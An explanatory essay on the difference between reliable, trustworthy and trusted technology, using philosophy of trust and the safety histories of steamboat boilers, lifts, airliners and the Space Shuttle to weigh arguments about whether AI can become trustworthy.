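# Can a technology that is not yet reliable become trustworthy?

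## What is the difference between a reliable, a trustworthy and a trusted technology?

A technology is reliable if it works consistently, and trustworthy if people are right to depend on it. Some technologies were neither at first but later became both, and people now often cite this history in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). When critics object that AI systems make mistakes nobody can predict, defenders often reply that aircraft were also dangerous until engineering and institutions made them safe.

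In everyday English, the meanings of "trust" and "rely on" overlap. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that it makes sense to say "I trust my scale" or "I rely on my cardiologist". This overlap causes confusion when people argue about whether to use a machine that sometimes fails, because a person can agree that the machine is reliable and still have good reasons not to depend on it.

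### Reliability, safety, trustworthiness and trust

The reliability of a smoke alarm in a hallway is how consistently it does its intended job under stated conditions. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) defines reliability in the technical sense as a system's capacity to perform its intended function without failure, and engineers typically model it as a probability over time. If R(t) is the probability that the alarm has not failed by time t, a reliable alarm's R(t) stays close to 1 for as many years as it hangs there. This probability applies only under the conditions it assumes. An alarm that works well in a dry hallway may go off every morning outside a steamy bathroom.

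Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it belongs to the whole system in use. For a smoke alarm, that system includes the alarm, the sleeping family, the route to the front door and whoever changes the battery. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes this view from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, and concludes that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accidents happen even when every component works perfectly. For example, the alarm may sound on time when the front door is locked and nobody can find the key. To show that high reliability isn't necessary, Dobbe uses weather prediction in aviation, where a wrong forecast may cost money but rarely endangers anyone, because crews can update it with live measurements and have trained for sudden changes. A safe system can therefore include an unreliable component,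 provided that people have designed the rest of the system to catch its errors.

A technology is trustworthy when it deserves to be relied on by particular people, for a particular task, under particular conditions. The same hallway alarm may be trustworthy for the family and useless to a deaf tenant who sleeps alone upstairs. Zanotti and colleagues describe a similar pattern in software for detecting skin cancer. Some of these systems match or outperform doctors in testing, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin, so a good average can hide a group of patients who should not rely on the result.

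How people will actually use the thing matters as well. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what they intend it to do.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
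3. The people who are supposed to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

A smoke alarm fails the third condition if toast sets it off so often that someone takes the battery out. Tate's own example is a self-driving car that suddenly needs its operator to act decisively after hours of boredom. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, so the car fails the condition even if its software does everything the designers wanted.

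Trust is the attitude or decision of relying on something whose failure could harm you. The family trusts the smoke alarm by going to sleep. A father who stays up all night sniffing for smoke does not trust it, even though the alarm is the same. This fits Ferrario's observation that philosophers have long treated trust and monitoring as opposites.

### Well-placed trust

Trust can exist without trustworthiness, and vice versa, because trust is something people do, while trustworthiness is a property of the technology. A family can trust a smoke alarm for years while its battery is dead. Another family can throw out a good alarm because their previous one kept waking them with false alarms.

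The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gives larger examples of both mistakes. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, because they wrongly believed it was more dangerous than the disease. A campaign to raise trust in general would have made the investors' mistake worse, while a campaign for general suspicion would have made the parents' mistake worse. O'Neill concludes that the practical aim is to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. Trust that matches trustworthiness in this way is well-placed.

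The popularity of a technology is therefore poor evidence that it is trustworthy. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, against 18% for journalists. Polls like this measure attitudes, which may not match the facts. She compares the error of inferring trustworthiness from trust to an advertisement claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. The buyers can be wrong, as can the millions of people who use a piece of software every day.

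Well-placed trust can also be partial. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied British air traffic controllers by observing them in two operations rooms and holding discussions with twelve of them. Some of the controllers' tools warn of possible conflicts between aircraft. One controller said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts. Another called a tool 90% "spot on" and had learned where to be careful with the rest. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that trust in a tool has "contours", regions where users rely on it more or less, and that the controllers work safely because they know where those regions lie. The study is small, and it records what controllers do and say without measuring how often the tools mislead them. Still, it suggests that a tool need not be nearly perfect for people to use it sensibly, provided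 they are trained, know its weaknesses and have time to act on them.

In a lecture, O'Neill argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete, and that they would not need it if they had proof. People therefore cannot wait for certainty before they trust, and some of their trust will be misplaced however careful they are.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would say that the family merely relies on its smoke alarm. Annette Baier's influential 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes relying on someone, which is counting on them to behave in a certain way for whatever reason, from trusting them, which is counting on their goodwill toward you. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in a shop may have to keep buying food there, and may count on new security guards to deter the poisoner. They still rely on the shop, although they no longer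 trust it. Similarly, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Later writers often turn this into a test, counting a relation as trust if its failure would be a betrayal. Baier's claim was weaker. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that she wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", so a failing short of betrayal would be enough. Machines do not meet even this weaker condition. Justice Everywhere's *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* contrasts a friend who gives away a secret with Google Maps sending a driver the wrong way. Blame may change what the friend does next time, but it will not change the route.

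This distinction entered AI policy through a quarrel over the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which, by the account of Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, came out on 8 April 2019. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had sat on the 52-member expert group behind the text. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", on the ground that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also thought that the phrase served industry as decoration for an investment strategy. The two complaints are separable, and only the conceptual one bears on what the word can mean. Zanotti and colleagues set it out as an argument:

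1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations toward the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that the word "trustworthy" does not apply to AI systems, much as colours do not apply to numbers. This does not imply that the systems are dangerous or unreliable, since the same argument would cover a smoke alarm that had worked for fifty years without a fault. The argument therefore doesn't support people who distrust AI because of its errors, and no reduction in the error rate could refute it.

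Both premises can be challenged. The second may not always hold. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, wrote in 1996 that machinery can only be relied on but that agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. Zanotti and colleagues regard such artificial agents as conjecture for now. The first premise is doubtful even for humans. Ferrario mentions a well-known counterexample, the confidence trickster, who depends on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Zanotti and colleagues instead propose a second notion of trust for machines that requires reliability plus such features as fairness, transparency and human oversight. They still call it trust because both kinds involve a vulnerable person who needs more assurance than good performance alone can give.

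A simpler reply keeps Baier's distinction and places the trust in the people behind the machine. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) gives the example of a person crossing a bridge, who trusts its builders and the people who maintain it. On this view, trust in a machine is reliance on the machine together with trust in the people who build, run and inspect it. The family relies on the alarm's sensor, but it trusts the manufacturer not to have switched to a cheaper sensor after the safety tests, and the testing laboratory not to have approved the alarm without proper checks. Those people can let the family down in Baier's full sense, and the family can hold them responsible. Freiman worries that the phrase "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility onto a thing that cannot bear any.

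This reply fits most of what people want the word to mean. Test results can support reliance on the machine, but trust in its makers needs different evidence, which O'Neill lists as evidence of their honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Making the machine more reliable does not make its makers more trustworthy, or the reverse. Metzinger himself warned that good, robust AI in the hands of an untrustworthy company or government would make unethical behaviour more effective.

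### Three claims about an unreliable technology

When somebody says that aircraft were dangerous once too, they could be defending any of three claims about AI or another new technology:

- It can become trustworthy.
- It probably will become trustworthy, if people do certain work.
- People should trust it now.

The first is a claim about what is possible, the second is a forecast, and the third is advice about a decision. Many disputes go wrong because one side attacks the third claim and the other defends the first.

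A technology that is unreliable today may still become trustworthy, because a failure rate describes a particular version of a system under particular conditions, and people can change both. They can redesign the part that fails, restrict the tasks, or add something that catches the errors, as air traffic controllers do. To conclude that the technology can never be trustworthy, a critic must also argue that nobody can remove or contain the cause of the failures. Dobbe argues something close to this when he calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. In his view, nobody can rule out unsafe outputs from such a flexible and inscrutable model, or establish safety without a definite context of use. Whether or not he is right, his argument is about the source of the unreliability, and today's error rate alone could not establish it.

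The fact that a technology could become trustworthy is not a reason to depend on its present version. Suppose a manufacturer announces that next year's smoke alarm will detect smouldering fires that this year's model misses. Even if the announcement is true, it gives a family no reason to rely more on the alarm they have. This leaves aside the special case of trusting people in advance to encourage good conduct.

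A single technology that went from dangerous to trustworthy is enough to refute the idea that early unreliability is always permanent. To show that a particular technology can do the same, its defenders need to identify what causes its failures and describe a workable way to remove or contain them.

The forecast needs more, because it depends on people as well as on engineering. Let W stand for the necessary work being done and T for the technology becoming trustworthy. Then

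P(T) = P(T | W) × P(W) + P(T | not W) × P(not W).

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has an 80% chance of becoming trustworthy if people do the necessary work, P(T | W), and a 10% chance if they don't. If the chance that they do the work, P(W), is 50%, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 45%. An optimist who quotes only the 80% ignores who will pay for the work and who will insist on it. Evidence for P(T | W) would include falling failure rates under comparable conditions and the record of similar technologies, including those that never became trustworthy. Evidence for P(W) would be budgets, laws, and penalties for skipping the work.

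Anyone who advises trusting a system today needs evidence of how it currently performs on the task and in the conditions at hand. How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that, compared with not relying on the system, relying on it brings a benefit B when it works and a loss L when it fails, and that it works with probability p. Relying on it is beneficial on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must exceed L / (B + L). If the loss equals the benefit, p must be above 50%. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, p must be above 99%. The quality of next year's model does not affect this calculation. The calculation assumes that the benefit and the loss fall on the same person, which they often do not.

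In practice nobody knows p exactly, so somebody has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. That depends on whose trust the decision requires, how much confidence is needed given the risks and benefits, and how much the available evidence justifies. For a self-driving car, the regulator, the insurer, the passenger and other drivers may each need a different argument. Tate compares machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to work out what load it would bear. A system may deserve reliance for some task before anyone can show that it does, and until then users cannot tell it apart from a system that does not.

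## How did boilers, lifts and airliners come to be trusted?

Steam boilers, lifts and airliners all killed people regularly in their early years, and most people now depend on them without thinking about it. They are rightly the standard examples of dangerous machines that engineers and institutions made safe. But each became safe over decades, through specific changes that some people had to discover and others had to pay for or impose.

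### Boilers

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which water is heated to make steam under pressure. If the metal is too weak for the pressure, the vessel bursts and throws scalding steam and pieces of iron at anyone nearby. Nineteenth-century steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries carried up to seven boilers each.

Three economists, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the danger year by year from records of lost boats and from the distances that passengers and crews travelled. Their yearly figures give roughly these totals, divided here at the two federal laws on boiler safety:

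| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38, up to the first law | 90 | 940 | 67 | 27 |
| 1839–52, up to the second law | 150 | 1,560 | 111 | 9 |
| 1853–60, after the second law | 47 | 580 | 72 | 3 |

The risk of dying per mile travelled fell by about 90% between the first period and the last, but annual deaths did not fall, because travel on these rivers grew more than fiftyfold between 1825 and 1860. These figures exclude deaths from fires and from boats hitting sunken trees.

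Much of the improvement came from small changes in design. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fires burning to save time on departure. The water level then dropped, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. In the years before 1852, boat owners widely adopted a separate pump, the "doctor", which fed the boilers even at the dock. Builders also replaced brittle cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and glass gauges let engineers see the water level. Boatbuilders could make these improvements one at a time because the western steamboat engine had settled into a standard form by the end of the 1830s.

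In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure.

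Few of the people who ran boilers learned of these results. The separate edition of the report had only 500 copies, and boat engineers, some of whom had trained for as little as three months, kept disagreeing about the causes. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in a report with a print run of 10,000.

Regulation failed several times before it worked. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but a state could regulate only trips within its own borders, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year. The law required two inspections a year but did not specify what the inspector should check. The boat's owner paid him $5 per inspection, his only pay for the work. Many inspections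 were careless and some were fraudulent.

Congress tried again in 1852. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. That number is hard to reconcile with the economists' data, which include fewer than 400 deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 combined. Either many of the deaths happened on other waters or the number is too high.

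The 1852 law created a federal inspection service that no longer depended on owners' fees. Its inspectors had to test every boiler each year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler tends to leak or crack in this test, whereas steam would have made it explode. The law also capped working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it, and let inspectors license engineers.

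Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate fell to roughly a third of what the earlier trend predicted, and of the years they tested, 1852 showed the clearest break in the trend. The law can't explain all of the drop, because the better pumps and gauges spread at about the same time, and safety had already improved somewhat before the law passed. The economists suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, though they didn't measure the effect of the research.

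Factory boilers took longer. Insurers inspected the boilers they covered, and in 1914–15 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote a common code for building them.

Passengers boarded steamboats in growing numbers before any of this happened, while the boilers were at their worst. This may have been sensible, because stagecoaches were probably more dangerous.

### Lifts

The most famous event in the history of lifts is Elisha Otis's demonstration at an exhibition in New York in 1854. Otis, a maker of hoists, rode up on a platform and cut the rope that held it. The rope's tension had held back a set of pads, and when the rope went slack, a spring pushed them into teeth on the guide rails, which stopped the platform from falling. Elevator World's *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"* confirms this much from newspapers of the time. It also cites a German technical journal from later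 that year, which said similar devices had long been in use.

The brake kept platforms from falling, but falling platforms were a small part of the danger. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019), a study of more than 1,000 accident descriptions, found very few mechanical failures. Most victims were workers using open freight lifts in factories and warehouses. They fell into unguarded shafts, leaned over a gate to look for the platform, or slipped while jumping onto the moving platform. In office buildings, people stepped through a half-open door when the lift was on another floor.

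Lift deaths rose for decades after Otis's demonstration as more buildings installed lifts. The Chicago health department counted an average of 13 deaths a year in the 1880s and 17 a year in 1901–05, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics*. A separate count that included the surrounding county found 401 fatal accidents between December 1904 and March 1916. The risk of a single ride is unknown because nobody counted trips.

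The US government's Bureau of Standards eventually studied where lift accidents happened. For *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, its engineers Oakes and Dickinson (1921) collected newspaper reports of 971 lift deaths across the country between January 1913 and July 1918, about 175 a year. They also studied state and city accident records, and the Bureau sent inspectors to examine thousands of landings. By far the largest share of accidents happened at the shaft door, and about a third were falls down the shaft. In a check of several hundred doors, 30% of the ordinary latches were out of order.

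The remedy was the interlock, a device that stops the lift from moving unless the door is closed and locked, and keeps the door locked unless the lift is there. Oakes and Dickinson estimated that well-designed interlocks might prevent 73.8% of fatal accidents. Pennsylvania and New Jersey already required them, but New York City did not. Interlocks also needed upkeep, and inspectors found that about 9% of those they checked in Pennsylvania's smaller cities and towns did not work.

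Local lift codes differed widely until ASME published a national one in 1921, 67 years after Otis cut the rope, according to ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*. By 2011 lifts killed about 27 people a year in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elevator accident kills woman in Manhattan; such events are rare* (2011). The article also cites a consumer website's estimate of 18 billion passenger trips a year, which assumes 20,000 trips for each of 900,000 lifts. If that estimate is about right, there was about one death for every 670 million trips.

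Driverless lifts are the usual example of public trust lagging behind a machine's reliability. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) describes how the industry had a driverless lift by 1900, but people walked in, saw no operator and walked out. In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers ran advertisements showing children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding the lift, and they added a soothing recorded voice and a red stop button. Driverless lifts became common in the 1950s, half a century after their invention.

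Much of that half-century was spent on engineering. The first push-button lifts suited private houses and small apartment buildings. According to the historian Lee Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, they answered one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only if they moved slowly. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. Engineers solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s, and in 1925 a team at the Otis company designed a system that collected several passengers on one trip. Even then, owners rarely used the operatorless version in busy buildings.

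Some of the delay came from distrust. In 1954 *The New Yorker*, quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, reported that self-service lifts outperformed human operators but the public was still "leery" of them. Owners of new buildings were installing automatic lifts and paying operators to run them until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. So trust lagged behind reliability, but probably by much less than fifty years.

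The advertisements and recorded voices made riders more comfortable with lifts that already worked, but did not make the lifts any less likely to fail. The same methods could have made people comfortable with a bad lift. The strike gave owners a better reason to switch, because it showed that human operators could fail too.

### The airliner record

Airliners are the strongest of the three cases. Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the risk of flying as the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die on it. The MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his worldwide figures. The last column converts them to deaths per billion boardings.

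| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths per billion boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 2,860 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 1,330 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 770 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 127 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 73 |

Airline passengers in 2018–22 were 39 times safer than fifty years earlier, and the risk had halved about once a decade. The figures include all fatal accidents and deliberate attacks, so they describe the whole system of pilots, airports, controllers and aircraft. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training and the work of government safety agencies all helped, but he did not test whether they did.

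The risk also varies by country. In 2018–22 it was about 1 in 80 million in the two safest groups of countries, while in the rest it was more than 36 times as high as in the safest group. Airlines everywhere buy many of the same aircraft models, so much of this gap must come from how people fly, maintain and regulate them.

The public did not always notice the improvement. Langlois and colleagues mention that Americans in the 1980s believed flying was getting more dangerous while it was getting safer.

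### One failure in a billion hours

Before a new model of airliner can carry passengers, a regulator must certify its design. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The sociologist John Downer (2009) reports in *When Failure is an Option* that the FAA requires that each safety-critical element of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. This requirement covers only catastrophic failures, meaning those that would probably destroy the aircraft or kill many people on board.

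The usual derivation of the number starts from past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that tenth, or one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives

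(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per hour.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a system for long enough to show directly that it meets the requirement. Manufacturers and certifiers rely on redundancy instead, which means giving the aircraft a backup that can do the same job if the first part fails. Suppose that a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and that engineers install two of them, either of which is enough. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in that period is

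0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. Engineers can measure the 1 in 10,000 by testing. The multiplication then takes them to a number that no laboratory could have confirmed.

This multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. Suppose just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both parts at once, such as a flood or a shared design flaw. The chance of losing both is then at least 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million, which is a hundred times the figure for independent failures. So the engineers also need to know how often the two parts will fail together, which is very hard to measure.

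Airliners have repeatedly failed in ways that the industry had thought impossible or very unlikely. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, one after another. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines below the ash and landed in Jakarta. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and its fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces, which engineers had judged impossible.

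Backups also add parts that can fail, such as the monitor that must detect an engine failure and respond correctly. Giving every monitor a backup would require another monitor, so at some point the designers must depend on a single part.

### Downer's explanation

If neither tests nor calculations can establish that a system fails only once in a billion hours, it is puzzling that airliners seem to manage it. Their accident record implies that critical systems do go more than a billion hours, on average, between catastrophic failures. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, makes this puzzle the centre of a book, and he summarises his answer in an article on Boeing, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

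1. To predict how often a machine will fail, engineers use tests and models, which always simplify the real world.
2. Each tenfold increase in reliability forces them to consider events ten times rarer, and so makes it more likely that something important is missing from the tests and models.
3. At a billion hours, the missing events matter so much that no analysis made in advance can justify the claimed reliability.
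4. Airliners nevertheless reached it, so something besides analysis must have got them there.
5. That something was experience. Manufacturers kept their designs stable, airlines flew them for enormous numbers of hours, and engineers studied each failure and corrected what had caused it.

The tests can miss causes of failure, as a 1988 flight in Hawaii shows. Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was at 24,000 feet when about eighteen feet of its roof tore away. The pilots landed it, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that engineers had two reasons to think this could not happen. They believed that cracks in the skin grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. They had also divided the skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect a crack, so that a rupture would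 open a small flap and let the air out safely. But salt water had crept between the layers of metal and corroded them, cracks had spread from the rivets, and the straps did not contain the damage.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air accidents, blamed the airline's poor maintenance. The airline replied that it had followed the FAA's rules, and Downer suspects that its maintenance was fairly typical. He puts more weight on the failure of the panel design. In his view, the engineers had a well-supported but false belief about how the metal would behave, and had not been careless. He first called such accidents "epistemic accidents" and later "rational accidents".

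The classification matters because investigators can learn more from some accidents than from others. The sociologist Charles Perrow had described "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults coincide in a complicated system. The same coincidence is unlikely to occur again, so investigating it does little to prevent the next accident. A manufacturer's false belief about metal fatigue, however, affects every aircraft of the same type. The same accident will probably happen again unless somebody corrects the belief, and correcting it makes the whole fleet safer.

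This also explains why stable designs are so important to Downer's account. Decades of flying a metal aircraft of familiar shape reveal many of its hidden weaknesses, and a modest new version keeps the corrections, but a radically new design has weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Manufacturers therefore had to delay or give up materials and layouts that might have given them an advantage over their competitors.

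The Safety Board does not write the aviation rules, so it can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer and the airline. Learning from failure also requires people to report it. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes and near misses, so the industry can learn from events that killed nobody.

Downer thinks regulators could never fully enforce the habits that mattered most. For example, they can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but no rule can define exactly what counts as light. Much therefore depended on managers being willing to pay for caution without a calculation to justify it. He sees signs that Boeing had become less willing to do so in the two 737 MAX crashes and in the panel that blew out of another MAX, apparently because bolts were missing.

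The first half of Downer's argument is hard to dispute. The ash cloud, the DC-10 and the Aloha roof were all events that competent people had ruled out. The second half is an inference from history. The long fall in Barnett's figures is what we would expect if the industry learned from its failures, but other causes, such as better pilot training, could produce a similar curve. If Downer is right, unfamiliar designs should produce more surprises than updated versions of old ones, even when both pass the same certification. Comparing the two would test his theory more fairly than the overall accident rate does.

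Passengers can be confident in airliners without settling this, because aircraft have now flown long enough for their record to be strong evidence in itself. Downer's theory matters more for machines without such a record, and he thinks aviation's methods transfer to them much less easily than people assume.

### What the three cases share

All three technologies succeeded, so comparing them cannot prove which of their common features were necessary. But in each case we can see what happened when one of those features was missing.

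Nobody could overlook a burst boiler or a body in a lift shaft, and investigators could trace such failures to a cause. But people also had to collect the cases and look for a pattern. Lifts had good brakes for decades before the Bureau of Standards showed how many people were dying at the doors.

Designs also changed slowly enough for the lessons to still apply. A pump that prevented explosions on one western steamboat would work on the next, because their engines were much the same. Downer's account of airliners also depends on designs changing slowly.

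The Franklin Institute, the Bureau of Standards and the Safety Board investigated machines that they neither made nor sold. Their findings helped only when they reached people who could act on them, so it mattered that few boatmen saw the first report on boilers.

Finally, somebody had the power to require safer machines. Inspectors under the 1838 steamboat law had no standard to apply, and the law had no measurable effect. The 1852 law required a test that a bad boiler would fail. Owners and manufacturers also did a good deal to improve safety without being forced, especially when a safer machine saved them money or kept their customers.

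These conditions took decades to put in place. Boiler explosions on the western rivers became rare over about thirty-five years. Almost seventy years passed between Otis's demonstration of his lift and a national code for lifts, and airliners have been improving for more than fifty years.

Much of the evidence came from accidents that killed people in the meantime. Boiler explosions killed more than 3,000 people on the western rivers between 1825 and 1860. Airline accidents killed about 2,860 people per billion boardings in 1968–77, compared with 73 at the latest rate. Society could withstand such losses and keep using the machines because even the worst single accident killed a limited number of people.

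People learned nothing new from many of these deaths. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, and almost 2,000 more people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers before the end of 1852. Better use of its findings would have saved only some of them. Interlocks, too, already existed when the Bureau of Standards began its survey. If the Bureau's estimate of 73.8% applies to the 971 lift deaths in its newspaper reports, good interlocks could have prevented about 700 of them.

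## Which technologies did not earn the trust that was asked for them?

The Space Shuttle never became safe enough for the routine flights its builders promised. Several governments gave up paperless voting machines because nobody could check their results. Nuclear power is harder to classify. Reactors have melted down more often than American regulators predicted in 1975, but they have killed far fewer people than coal. People who argue that dangerous machines eventually become safe rarely mention these cases.

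### The Space Shuttle

NASA promised that the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft, would fly cheaply and often. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA justified the cost by planning 50 missions a year. The Shuttle flew nine in 1985, its busiest year. NASA expected it to be far safer than any other spacecraft, so it gave crews no means of escape except ejection seats on the first four flights. It also put astronauts on the first orbital flight, in 1981, instead of sending the vehicle up empty first. After the fourth flight, President Reagan declared that the Shuttle would be "fully operational". In January 1986, on the 25th mission, the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board, including a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe.

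In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

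The managers did not base their number on the history of rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might reduce a mature rocket's failure rate to slightly below 1 in 100, and each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials objected that the rockets in this count had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at NASA, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that "statistics don't count for anything."

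Feynman made his own rough estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half of that period and three times in the second. Engineers were clearly fixing the faults, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, which gives

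250,000 / 500 = 500 engine-missions per surprise.

A Shuttle had three engines and could survive some failures, so Richard Feynman concluded that nobody could justify putting the risk of mission failure from unknown engine faults alone below 1 in 500. NASA's managers claimed that the risk from all engine faults was 1 in 100,000.

The engineers turned out to have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate for NASA how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The table combines estimates made at the time with the recalculated results, as given in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) and *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Two of the earlier estimates come from the Los Angeles Times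 article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, in which NASA's director of shuttle operations remembered a less extreme official figure than the one Feynman reported.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers before *Challenger*, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA before *Challenger*, according to its director of shuttle operations | 1 in 10,000 |
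| Working engineers before *Challenger* | about 1 in 100 |
| NASA's consultants just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| A limited assessment in 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Hindsight, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 |
| Hindsight, for *Challenger*'s last flight in 1986 | 1 in 10 |
| Hindsight, for the final flights in 2011 | 1 in 90 |

The hindsight figures may exaggerate the early danger. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing 24 missions before the first loss is 0.9^24, or about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the true risk was somewhat lower. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is much harder to defend, because NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. At that risk, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

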